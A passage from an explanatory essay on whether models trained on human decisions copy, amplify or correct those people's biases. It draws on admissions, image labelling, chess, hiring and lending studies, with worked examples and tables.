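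Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination in Britain. The commission found the school guilty of discrimination. It concluded that the school might have refused interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

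In *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) judged that the program had added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". They based this on how closely the program matched the panel.

### What a 95% match can hide

A close overall match can hide a large change in the gap between groups. *BRIDGE the Gap*, the analysis of software that scores English learners' work, breaks down the scoring errors and finds that the gap widens when the software wrongly gives high scores to one group and wrongly withholds them from the other. The table applies this to an imaginary school with 2,000 applicants, where two programs each agree with the panel on 95% of applicants.

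| Applicants interviewed | By the panel | By program A | By program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 with European names | 425 (25%) | 425 (25%) | 455 (27%) |
| 300 with other names | 60 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 30 (10%) |
| Gap | 5 points | 5 points | 17 points |

Each program disagrees with the panel on 100 applicants. Program A's errors cancel out within each group. Program B rejects 30 applicants with non-European names whom the panel would have interviewed, and its extra interviews all go to people with European names.

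At St George's, disagreement on 5% to 10% of 2,000 applicants would have meant 100 to 200 people, more than the 60 whom the bias may have excluded. But Lowry and Macpherson describe the 90% to 95% figure as a correlation, while IEEE Spectrum describes it as a rate of agreement. A high correlation would be equally weak evidence about the gap. If a program copied the panel's grades exactly but then subtracted half a standard deviation from the grades of a randomly chosen 15% of applicants, its correlation with the panel would still be about 0.98.

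In 1979 the school had grades from both the assessors and the program for the same applicants, so it could have compared the two gaps directly, but Lowry and Macpherson report no such comparison. Their claim is plausible because Franglen built the penalties from past decisions, but the match alone doesn't establish it.

Removing the assessors' inconsistency could also have widened the gap slightly. Suppose the panel's grades follow a bell curve, a quarter of applicants with European names pass, and prejudice lowers everyone else's grade by half a standard deviation. The panel would pass about 12% of the others, a gap of 13 points. Now suppose a program copied the assessors' shared judgement but not their random variation, and had a correlation of 0.9 with their grades. If it still passed a quarter of applicants with European names, it would pass about 11% of the others, a gap of 14 points.

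The change could be larger for individual applicants, as it is for callers who can no longer reach a patient agent. The program applied its penalty every time, which helped some people who would have met a harsh assessor but removed the chance that a dissenting assessor would pass someone just below the cutoff. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, warns that software can make past discrimination worse in this way, "by applying it as a rule".

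The program also preserved the assessors' attitudes from the 1970s. If they became less prejudiced after 1982, the unchanged program would have been more biased than the people it replaced. But its fixed rules gave the commission concrete evidence, which is harder to get from a panel's private judgements.

The problem was hard to see from the makeup of the school's student body. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge (1995) explains in *Figure it out* that many rejected applicants later entered through clearing, the process by which British universities fill places still vacant after exam results. This was how 37% of the non-Caucasian students got in, compared with 11% of the Caucasian students.

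The St George's case provides evidence about how decisions pass into a copy, but much less about what caused those decisions. Lowry and Macpherson suggest that selectors might avoid women because they expect them to take time off for family reasons. That would be an incentive if the absences caused problems for the selectors or their hospitals, but the editorial offers no evidence that it influenced the assessors at St George's.

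### How the measure changes the answer

Part of the dispute over whether models mirror or amplify bias comes from how researchers measure amplification. An early measure from Zhao and colleagues took the pictures in which a model detected an object, such as a keyboard, and compared the share of men in them with the share in the labelled data. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky re-examined the model's predictions and found that this comparison could mislead.

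Men appeared in 70% of the pictures labelled as containing a keyboard and 83% of those in which the model detected one. The error came from the model labelling the person a man too often when a picture contained a keyboard. It did not detect keyboards too readily in pictures of men, since it detected them in only 0.20% of those pictures, when 0.32% contained one.

The early measure ignored how common each group was, so it misclassified objects such as ovens. Men made up about 71% of the people in the whole collection but appeared in only 56% of the pictures with ovens, so ovens appeared with women more often than chance would predict. The measure still counted ovens as associated with men, because men appeared in more than half of those pictures. When the model exaggerated the association with women, the measure counted the change as a reduction in bias.

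Wang and Russakovsky's replacement calculates the two directions separately. For the effect of a person's group on the predicted outcome, it is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{a,t}\left[y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\right]$$

where $\Delta_{at}$ is the predicted rate of outcome $t$ in group $a$ minus the true rate. The value of $y_{at}$ is 1 if the group and outcome occur together more often than chance would predict, and 0 otherwise. The sum is divided by the number of groups times the number of outcomes. For the call-centre copy that cut off 20% of fluent callers instead of 30%, and 35% of other callers instead of 40%, the measure gives $(10 - 5)/2$, or 2.5 percentage points of amplification.

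The cut-off that turns scores into answers can also create amplification. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off to make the predicted share match the data, and the early measure of amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction from Zhao and colleagues had reduced it only to 0.021. This supports the mirror view of what the model had learned, although anyone using the original cut-off would still have got exaggerated answers. Moving the cut-off wouldn't help with identical loan files, because any cut-off accepts all of them or none.

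Small results need particular caution because networks that differ only in their random starting point can be equally accurate and still show different amounts of amplification. Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 recent fairness papers reported their results without error bars.

Later measures have not ended the dispute. *DPA* (2024) compares how well a second model predicts the outcome from the group, first using the true labels and then using the model's answers. For image captions, *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) notes that one existing measure can give inconsistent scores depending on which software converts the sentences into numbers.

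The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky tested which pronouns a language model associated with different occupations. The model's amplification score was 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to Wikipedia text and −0.125 relative to US employment statistics.

An amplification score near zero doesn't make a model fair, either. COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, showed almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off Wang and Russakovsky tested. But the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly classed as high risk differed greatly between the two racial groups they compared.

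## The case that copies do better than the people they learned from

An amplification score compares a model's answers with people's, but it doesn't show whose are better. A copy that leaves out the workers' random mistakes can make better decisions than they did, even though it learned only from their work. Psychologists tested this idea on clinicians and admissions committees more than fifty years ago.

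### Replacing a judge with a formula

Judgemental bootstrapping means replacing a person with a model of that person's own decisions. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist has learned something from experience, but is sometimes tired or distracted and may rate identical cases differently. Because the centre rarely finds out what happened to its callers, it can fit a formula to the psychologist's ratings but not to the outcomes. The formula will apply the psychologist's usual policy every time.

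Goldberg noted that Bowman had already applied a similar rationale to business in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (1963). If a manager's usual policy is sound and the departures from it are erratic, a rule fitted to the manager's past decisions should do better than the manager.

To test the idea, Goldberg used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed roughly half of the patients as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's profile of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, and rated how psychotic it looked on an 11-step scale. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the diagnoses.

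For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula matched the true diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The table gives correlations with the diagnosis, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| | Psychologists | Formulas fitted to their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average rating of all 29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Typical individual | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

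When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still beat 72% of the psychologists. But a formula fitted to the average of all 29 ratings was slightly worse than the average itself. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to improve.

### When the formula wins

Goldberg explained these results with the lens model equation, which splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

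$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true outcomes.
- $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum of the recorded facts predicts the outcomes.
- $R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum of the same facts predicts the judge's ratings. It is low if the judge is inconsistent.
- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the facts roughly the right weights.
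- $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of scores.

The formula that replaces the judge has an accuracy of $G R_e$, so the gain from using it is

$$G R_e - r_a = G R_e\,(1-R_s) - C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

For Goldberg's typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. Removing the inconsistency added about 0.07, and losing the psychologist's skill at judging combinations subtracted a little under 0.05. The difference is the gain of roughly 0.03 in the table.

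A formula therefore outperforms a judge by the most when the judge weighs the facts sensibly but inconsistently and sees little that a weighted sum would miss. Kaufmann and Wittmann report in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) that Camerer reviewed the evidence in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) and concluded that the method works well across many types of judgement. They objected that his review included artificial laboratory tasks.

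Kaufmann and Wittmann's meta-analysis combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks. The formula's average gain over the judge was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13, and the formula did better in 42 tasks. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts included zero. They could correct for measurement error and similar problems in 44 tasks. After the correction, the average gain rose to 0.23 and was larger for experts than for novices. The direction of the overall result is fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on the correction.

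Some of the individual tasks are close to the work that companies now want to automate. In Dawes's 1971 study of graduate admissions, a formula used four facts about each of 111 applicants to copy one committee's decisions. Its predictions of the faculty's later ratings of the students were better than the committee's by 0.06. For 43 bank loan officers judging which companies would go bankrupt, the gain was 0.03. For 16 managers predicting which life insurance salesmen would succeed, the formula did worse than the managers by 0.08.

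These gains do not show that a formula removes the effect of an incentive. A correlation doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. If paying loan officers by volume led them to add ten points to every applicant's score, their scores would correlate with repayment as well as before, and a formula fitted to those scores would add the ten points too. If it instead led them to give too much weight to the size of the loan, $G$ would fall, and the formula would have the same low $G$ because it uses the officers' weights. Cronbach and Gleser warned in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, that if judges share a misconception about the facts, "the simulation method will also use a less-than-optimal strategy".

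A copy can thus be more accurate than the workers while keeping all of the incentive effect. Suppose the timed support agents aim for seven minutes on a problem that needs nine, and their actual times average seven minutes with a standard deviation of three. Their root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{2^2+3^2}$, or about 3.6 minutes. A copy that always takes seven minutes is off by two. The timer causes all of the copy's squared error, compared with less than a third of the agents'.

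### Chess players and the models that beat them

Judgemental bootstrapping compares a formula with the judge it copied. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) sets a higher standard, by which a model "transcends" its data if it outperforms every person who contributed to that data.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can't outperform the best expert it learned from by sampling from the probabilities it has learned, at least when all the experts handle the same mix of cases. A perfect copy gives each action the average of the probabilities the experts gave it. Its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. Lowering the temperature can change this, because the model then favours the action with the most support among the experts. They showed that a low enough temperature lets the model beat the best expert exactly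 when always taking the likeliest action would.

Even a single expert can be enough. Suppose the expert picks at random with probability $\rho$ and otherwise takes the best action. With $m$ possible actions, only one of them best, the expert takes it with probability

$$(1-\rho) + \frac{\rho}{m}$$

If there are ten actions and $\rho$ is 0.9, the expert takes the best action 19% of the time and each of the others 9% of the time. A copy that learned from this expert takes the best action every time when its temperature is close to zero.

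Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on human games from the chess site Lichess. Their models read each game as text and learned to predict the next character, without access to a board or the rules. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. To rate the models, the researchers had each play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program.

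The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. They surpassed the players in their data only at low temperatures, and the model trained on players rated up to 1500 never surpassed the players in its data.

The researchers also used Stockfish to analyse 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players, comparing the moves the model would choose at different temperatures.

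| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the model's move | Moves that were Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The improvement averages about two percentage points, but the gains are larger in a few positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the sensible move is usually the most common choice, and sampling at a low temperature selects it.

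The third model may have failed to improve on its players because their moves varied less. In common positions, players rated up to 1000 chose a wider range of moves than those rated up to 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player isn't just a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. If stronger players tend to make the same mistakes, a vote among them won't correct those mistakes.

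Chess is also an unusually favourable test, because the players wanted to win and the rating measures winning. But a bonus that rewards something other than good work can lead many workers to take the same bad action.

### Errors that workers share

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform its sources. The first, "skill denoising", is the effect seen in chess, and it requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated. In "skill selection", the model learns from whichever experts know a topic best. In "skill generalization", it combines pieces of knowledge that no single expert had all of.

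To study denoising, they invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts who each knew some of them. They replaced each fact an expert didn't know with a false one, chosen at random and independently for each expert. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on text by 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but was only about as accurate as the individual experts at a temperature of one.

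Abreu and colleagues caution that real people who lack expertise often share misconceptions, so their errors are usually correlated. A shared pay scheme also correlates workers' errors. Suppose the expert who chose the best of ten actions 19% of the time is offered a bonus that draws a quarter of the expert's errors to one tempting action. The expert now takes the tempting action about 20% of the time, slightly more often than the best one, and a copy with a temperature near zero takes it every time. When there are many possible actions, an incentive can therefore dominate a copy's behaviour without having influenced most of the workers' decisions.

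If the bonus had drawn only a fifth of the errors, the tempting action's share would have been about 16%. The copy would then have taken the best action every time, removing the incentive's effect. This is the strongest reason to expect a copy to behave better than workers under a bonus.

Pooling data from employers with different incentives could help in the same way. Suppose four companies each have a bonus that draws a quarter of the errors to one tempting action, and that action is different in each company. In the combined data, each tempting action has a share of about 11%, well below the best action's 19%.

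Skill selection might also keep a copy from learning the workers' incentives, since some workers ignore the bonus. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues proved that transcendence by this route requires each to contribute more examples, on the whole, where that expert is the better of the two. Paying by volume tends to produce the opposite pattern. If a hurried agent closes twelve calls an hour and a careful one closes eight, the hurried agent supplies 60% of the recordings. Unless the two can be distinguished in the record, a copy will learn more from the agent who responded most to the incentive.

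Accuracy and bias can also rise together when a copy removes noise, as they did in the network that judged sad and happy faces.

### A recruiter with a bonus and a bias

Inconsistency can also be useful, because it shows what happens when people depart from their usual choices. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, built a model of this in hiring. A recruiter can interview only one of two candidates and earns a bonus $r$ if the chosen candidate passes. The stronger candidate passes with probability $p_1$ and the weaker one with probability $p_0$. The recruiter has a bias worth $b$ in favour of the weaker candidate, and also experiences random shocks, $\eta$, such as a change of mood. The recruiter interviews the stronger candidate when

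$$r p_1 + \eta > r p_0 + b$$

Suppose the candidates' chances are 60% and 30%, and the bonus is $100. The stronger candidate is worth $30 more to the recruiter on average. If the recruiter's bias towards the weaker candidate is worth $50, the weaker candidate gets the interview unless a shock of more than $20 favours the stronger one.

An engineer then trains an algorithm on many such decisions. The data show each candidate's type and whether the candidate received an offer, but not who had an interview, so an applicant who was never interviewed looks the same as one who failed the interview. If the recruiter picks the stronger type with probability $q$, the algorithm learns a success rate of $q p_1$ for the stronger type and $(1-q)p_0$ for the weaker type. It then always picks the type with the higher rate. The table compares this algorithm with a copy that always makes the recruiter's most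 likely choice.

| How often the recruiter picks the stronger type | Learned success rate, stronger type | Learned success rate, weaker type | Algorithm predicting offers always picks | Copy of the recruiter always picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 24% | Weaker | Weaker |
| 40% | 24% | 18% | Stronger | Weaker |

In the top row, both systems do worse than the recruiter, who interviewed the stronger type one time in five. In the bottom row, the recruiter is still biased, but chooses erratically enough to show that the stronger type performs better. The algorithm that predicts offers corrects the bias, while the copy follows it every time. The algorithm still underestimates the stronger type's advantage. It predicts that the stronger type succeeds a third more often than the weaker type, when it actually succeeds twice as often.

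The bonus in this model is a helpful incentive because it rewards the result the employer wants, so a larger bonus makes the recruiter pick the stronger candidate more often. A harmful incentive, such as the fear of blame when an unusual hire fails, would instead be part of the bias $b$.

Cowgill also ran a field experiment at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would receive a job offer. Over about a year, the algorithm scored roughly 40,000 new applications and gave around 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these applicants automatically got an interview, while the rest went through the usual human screening. Interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

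The comparison isolated applicants whom the algorithm favoured but the human screeners would have rejected. About 37% passed their interviews, and they were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both favoured. They were also more likely to accept an offer, by 18% according to the paper's abstract and about 15% according to its results section. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, measured by lines of code added and deleted. The algorithm also increased hiring of women, racial minorities and applicants from less prestigious colleges.

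This is strong evidence that an algorithm trained on a company's past hiring can find good applicants whom the company's screeners miss. The evidence that noise made this possible is weaker. Cowgill writes that the largest benefits came from applicants whom screeners had judged inconsistently, but the section on the role of noise is blank in the March 2020 draft.

Using such an algorithm could also make screeners more consistent, leaving future versions with less of the variation they would need to learn. In one part of the experiment, screeners who knew the algorithm's choice agreed with it for 85% of the applicants who hadn't withdrawn, compared with 60% for screeners who judged independently.

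### Choosing applicants in order to learn

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) found that ordinary prediction had a different effect on who got interviews. The study covered 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters had rejected about 95% of the applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired about a tenth of those it interviewed.

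Li and colleagues built a standard supervised learning algorithm, which predicts from past examples whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. They compared it with one that also explores. The exploring algorithm scores an applicant as

$$\hat{E}[Y \mid X] + \alpha\,B(X)$$

where the first term is the predicted chance that the company would hire an applicant with characteristics $X$. The bonus, $B(X)$, is larger for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the training data, because interviewing them teaches the algorithm more. The weight $\alpha$ was 1.96, so the score is the top of a 95% confidence range. An applicant with a predicted chance of 10% and a margin of 15 points scores 25%, ahead of one with a chance of 20% and a margin of 3 points.

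| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Interviewed applicants the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

When the researchers trained both algorithms to predict offers instead of hires, the supervised version reduced the Black and Hispanic share of interviews to under 2%, and the exploring version raised it to about 15%. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants.

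The algorithms never chose anyone in practice, so their hiring rates are estimates from past records. Nobody knows how an applicant without an interview would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and Li and colleagues dealt with it mainly by giving more weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those the algorithms would have chosen. This method works only if recruiters weren't acting on useful information missing from the data. Li and colleagues could check this because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random. Applicants who passed a strict screener were no more likely to be hired than those who passed a lenient one, so recruiters don't seem to have had much useful information beyond what was in the data.

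The study also tested something close to judgemental bootstrapping, by training a model to predict which applicants recruiters would interview. Among applicants who were interviewed, those with higher scores from this model were no more likely to be hired. The researchers then had the recruiter model and the supervised algorithm each select half of these applicants. The company had hired about 7% of those selected only by the recruiter model, compared with 17% of those selected only by the supervised algorithm. In terms of the lens model, the recruiters' $G$ was probably close to zero at this stage. Applying their policy more consistently couldn't help, because the policy had little connection to success.

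### Why the two hiring studies differ

Both studies report better hires, but standard prediction increased the hiring of minorities in Cowgill's experiment and reduced their share of interviews in the comparison by Li and colleagues. This may be partly because Cowgill's algorithm only added interviews, so it could help applicants whom screeners would have rejected without taking interviews from others. In the other study, each algorithm replaced the recruiters and filled the same number of places, so choosing one applicant meant dropping another.

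In Cowgill's theory, the amount of noise in human decisions matters. Screeners at the company that Li and colleagues studied were inconsistent. One at the 75th percentile for leniency passed applicants about 50% more often than one at the 25th. Even so, there were few examples of success to learn from. The company hired roughly 530 people over the whole period, and fewer than 30 of them (under 5%) were Black or Hispanic. An algorithm that only exploits existing data has little basis for selecting applicants from a group with so few past hires. The exploring algorithm gives these applicants a bonus because it has little data on people like them.

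The contrast is more puzzling given how the studies treated applicants who weren't interviewed. Cowgill's algorithm counted them as failures, so any group that recruiters rarely interviewed would have looked weak. Li and colleagues trained only on applicants who were interviewed, because counting the rest as failures confuses the recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality. Their supervised algorithm should therefore have inherited less of the recruiters' bias, yet it was the one that reduced the minority share.

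The recruiters may have differed too. As Cowgill points out, an algorithm can count inexperience against applicants and still help inexperienced people, if the screeners it replaces penalised them more. The same algorithm could reduce bias at one company and increase it at another. Each study had different recruiters, jobs and data, so there is no way to tell which of these explanations matters most.

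The successful algorithms in both studies learned from interview results as well as recruiters' choices. A behavioural clone trained only on who got an interview would have had no evidence that the recruiters were overlooking good people. But interview results are also human judgements, and interviewers have their own incentives. In an extension of Cowgill's model, interviewers undervalue the stronger type's successes, and if they undervalue them enough, no amount of noise in recruiters' choices lets the algorithm correct the bias. If recruiters and interviewers both fear blame for an unusual hire, training on interview results could preserve the effect of that fear.

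## Lending: copying the officer's decision or predicting repayment

Banks can learn from loan repayment, which is a more objective result than an interviewer's verdict. A bank can train a model to predict a loan officer's decision or to predict whether the applicant would repay. The same fault in the officers' decisions can affect these two models in opposite ways.

Researchers have also measured directly how pay changes those decisions, which they have rarely managed in other occupations where models copy people.

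### A US bank that began to pay for volume

In 2004 the small-business loan officers of a large US commercial bank earned a fixed salary for screening applications. In January 2005 the bank tried a different contract on about half the officers in its New England division. These officers received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus based half on the dollar value of their loans, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they reached decisions. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, compared the two groups before and after the change, using data on more than 30,000 applications and 130 officers.

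The bank moved officers to the contract if their personnel records happened to be in one of two computer systems left over from a merger. The assignment wasn't randomized, but in 2004 the two groups had received similar applications and lent on similar terms, so the contract is the most likely cause of the later differences.

Under the bonus, officers approved more applications. The number and quality of applications barely changed, although managers had hoped officers would go out and find new customers. In 2005, officers on volume pay approved 59% of applications, compared with 51% for officers on salary. Agarwal and Ben-David estimate that the new contract raised the number of loans per officer by 31% and the average loan size by 15%. Officers on volume pay granted more than the applicant had asked for in 17% of approvals, compared with about 3.5% for salaried officers.

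About 5.2% of loans made under volume pay fell at least 90 days behind within a year, compared with 4.2% of other loans. After adjustment, the increase was 1.2 percentage points, or 28% of the usual rate (the abstract gives 24%). The bank ended the trial in early 2006, when its risk managers reported the defaults.

A loan officer interviews each applicant and may come away with doubts that no credit score reflects. Lenders call this soft information. Under volume pay, the weight that officers gave to outside credit scores nearly doubled, while the weight on their own risk ratings fell by about two-thirds, to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since defaults rose while the recorded quality of the loans stayed the same, Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers had been overlooking bad news that wasn't in the scores.

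This may make the officers on volume pay easier to copy. A model given only the written file can reproduce decisions based on a credit score but not those based on an interview. A bank that judged its models by how often they agreed with the officers might therefore prefer the one trained on the officers on volume pay, whose loans defaulted more.

### The same files under three pay schemes

The New England officers weren't all judging the same applications. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) avoided this problem by running an experiment with 206 loan officers from Indian banks, who typically had ten years' experience. The officers judged real small-business loan applications that a lender had already processed, so the researchers knew how the granted loans had turned out. Each session had six files: four loans that performed, one that defaulted and one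 application that the lender had refused.

The researchers randomly assigned a pay scheme to each officer for each session. The table shows the payments in rupees and the unadjusted results.

| Pay scheme | Approved loan performs | Approved loan defaults | Application refused | Share of all files approved | Share of defaulting loans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 72% | 72% |
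| Bonus for every loan | 20 | 20 | 0 | 84% | 81% |
| Large reward and penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | 69% | 61% |

The bonus for every loan raised approvals by about 8 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between officers and files. An officer who cared only about money would have approved everything under that scheme, but the officers still refused 16% of the files. Cole and colleagues take this as a sign that the officers also cared about their careers or reputations. Several incentives therefore affect loan officers' decisions, and some restrain the others.

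The officers approved well over half of the files under both the baseline and the bonus. If a model imitating them had been unable to distinguish between the files and had always chosen the most likely action, it would have approved every file under both pay schemes. Its decisions would have shown no effect of pay, as with the stricter officers in the earlier loan example.

The bonuses may have changed the officers' ratings of applicants as well as their lending decisions. The officers rated each applicant's credit quality and knew that the ratings didn't affect their pay. Under the bonus for every loan, the ratings were about 0.15 standard deviations more favourable. But this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the particular officers and files, and in the US trial the average rating didn't change. If bonuses do inflate ratings, a model that uses the officer's rating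 as an input will have data that makes risky applicants look safer than they are, whatever it is trained to predict.

### Borrowers whom the bank never sees

Training a model to predict repayment may not avoid the officers' faults, because officers still influence the data. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if an officer grants the loan. This is the same selective labels problem as in the hiring studies.

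A bank with such records can train a model in three ways. It can use all the applications to predict the officer's decision, which is behavioural cloning. It can use only the granted loans to predict repayment. Or it can use all the applications to predict repayment, counting every refusal as a failure to repay. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom*, asked what happens to each kind of model as the decision-makers become more biased against a group.

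They explain their model mainly through police searches, but it applies to loans too. Each applicant has recorded characteristics $X$, such as income, and others, $U$, that the officer notices but doesn't record. $R$ is 1 for members of the group the officer disfavours and 0 for everyone else. $Y$ is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. The officer's payoff from granting a loan is

$$Y - c - \tau R$$

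and the payoff from refusing is zero. Here $c$ is the cost of making a loan, and $\tau$ is the additional cost that the officer attaches to lending to the disfavoured group. The officer therefore grants the loan ($S = 1$) when

$$E[Y \mid X, U, R] \geq c + \tau R$$

The officer lends when the chance of repayment, judged on everything the officer can see, is high enough. The required chance is $\tau$ higher for the disfavoured group.

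Suppose applicants from this group have identical files, but in person the officer can distinguish four equally common types, who repay with probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The group's average repayment probability is 75%, and an unbiased officer would require at least 70% from each applicant. The table shows how each kind of training data would change as the officer raises that requirement for the group.

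| Officer's requirement | Share of the group approved | Repayment rate among approved | Repayment rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (no bias) | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| 80% | 50% | 85% | 42.5% |
| 90% | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |

The second and fourth columns get worse for the group as the bias grows, but the third gets better. The officer with the strongest bias lends only to the group's very best applicants, who nearly all repay. A model trained on those loans therefore predicts that people with this kind of file are very likely to repay.

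### Why one model reverses the bias and another inherits it

Rambachan and Roth call the effect in the third column bias reversal. Their first theorem, applied to lending, implies that as $\tau$ rises, the predicted repayment rate among approved members of the group, $E[Y \mid X, R=1, S=1]$, rises or stays the same for every kind of file.

The proof splits the officer's estimate of an applicant into two parts: the average for people with the same file, and the amount by which this applicant seems better or worse in person. The officer lends only if the second part exceeds some cut-off. More bias means a higher cut-off, and raising a cut-off can't lower the average of the people above it. For the other group, the cut-off doesn't depend on $\tau$, so the model's predictions don't change. A bank that lends whenever predicted repayment exceeds a fixed level will therefore lend to at least as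 many members of the disfavoured group as it would with fairer officers.

The second theorem is about the copy, which predicts $E[S \mid X, R=1]$, the chance that the officer approves. This is the share of applicants above the cut-off, so it falls or stays the same as the officer becomes more biased, and the copy inherits the bias. If the copy also takes the most likely action, it refuses everyone in the bottom row of the table, although the officer approved a quarter of them.

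A third theorem, with a similar proof, shows that a model that counts refusals as failures also inherits the officer's bias. When a biased officer refuses applicants who might have repaid, the data record them as certain failures. Cowgill's hiring algorithm used labels of this kind, which is why it could correct recruiters' bias only if their decisions were inconsistent.

Bias reversal raises the model's repayment predictions for the group but makes them less accurate. In the bottom row, it predicts 90% repayment when the true average is 75%. If the bank lends to everyone in the group who has such a file, a quarter will default.

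The theorems also describe how predictions change as bias grows, but they do not establish how fair any particular model is. A model that copies a mildly biased officer could still treat the group better than some other officer would.

### What has to be true of the officers and the data

Bias reversal depends on several assumptions.

- **The outcome is free of bias.** This is more plausible for repayment than for a supervisor's rating. It could still fail if the bank charged the disfavoured group higher interest, since larger payments are harder to keep up.
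- **The officer sees something useful that the data lack.** Without it, approved and refused applicants with the same file would be equally likely to repay, and the officer's bias wouldn't change what the model learned about them.
- **The bias acts like an extra cost.** Rambachan and Roth warn that other kinds of discrimination, such as stereotypes about who repays, might lead to different results.
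- **The model can tell which group an applicant belongs to.** US law forbids lenders to use race. If the other facts in the file reveal it fully, the theorem still holds, but if they reveal it only partly, the effect can go in either direction.
- **There is plenty of data.** The proofs describe the best possible predictor, and they assume that nobody has corrected the data for the officers' selection.

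Rambachan and Roth show that the results hold even when officers are inconsistent, as long as the random errors in their estimates are unrelated to repayment and the unrecorded facts, and follow a suitably regular distribution.

Li and colleagues found little sign that recruiters screening résumés knew anything useful beyond the record, but the New England trial suggests that loan officers did, because defaults rose when they stopped using their private information. Bias reversal is therefore more plausible in lending where officers interview applicants than in résumé screening.

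### A simulation with New York police searches

Rambachan and Roth tested their results on records from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, under which police stopped more than four million pedestrians and searched over 350,000 of them between 2008 and 2013. Bias works in the opposite direction here, because police search the disfavoured group more often and on weaker suspicion, so a smaller share of those searches finds anything.

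The researchers kept only stops of Black and non-Hispanic white people that had led to a search, and split them into two parts. They used the first part to fit a formula that predicted whether an officer would find contraband. The formula used the person's age, sex, build and race, the time and place, and the officer's stated reason for the stop. In the second part, they erased the results of searches whose predicted risk fell below a chosen threshold. They could create as much bias as they wanted by setting a lower threshold for Black people than for white people. They always kept the results of half the searches, and varied the Black share of that half from 80% to 95%.

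They then trained new models on the remaining data, without the officer's reason for the stop. As the simulated bias grew, the model that predicted contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. The models that predicted the search itself, or that counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more Black people there.

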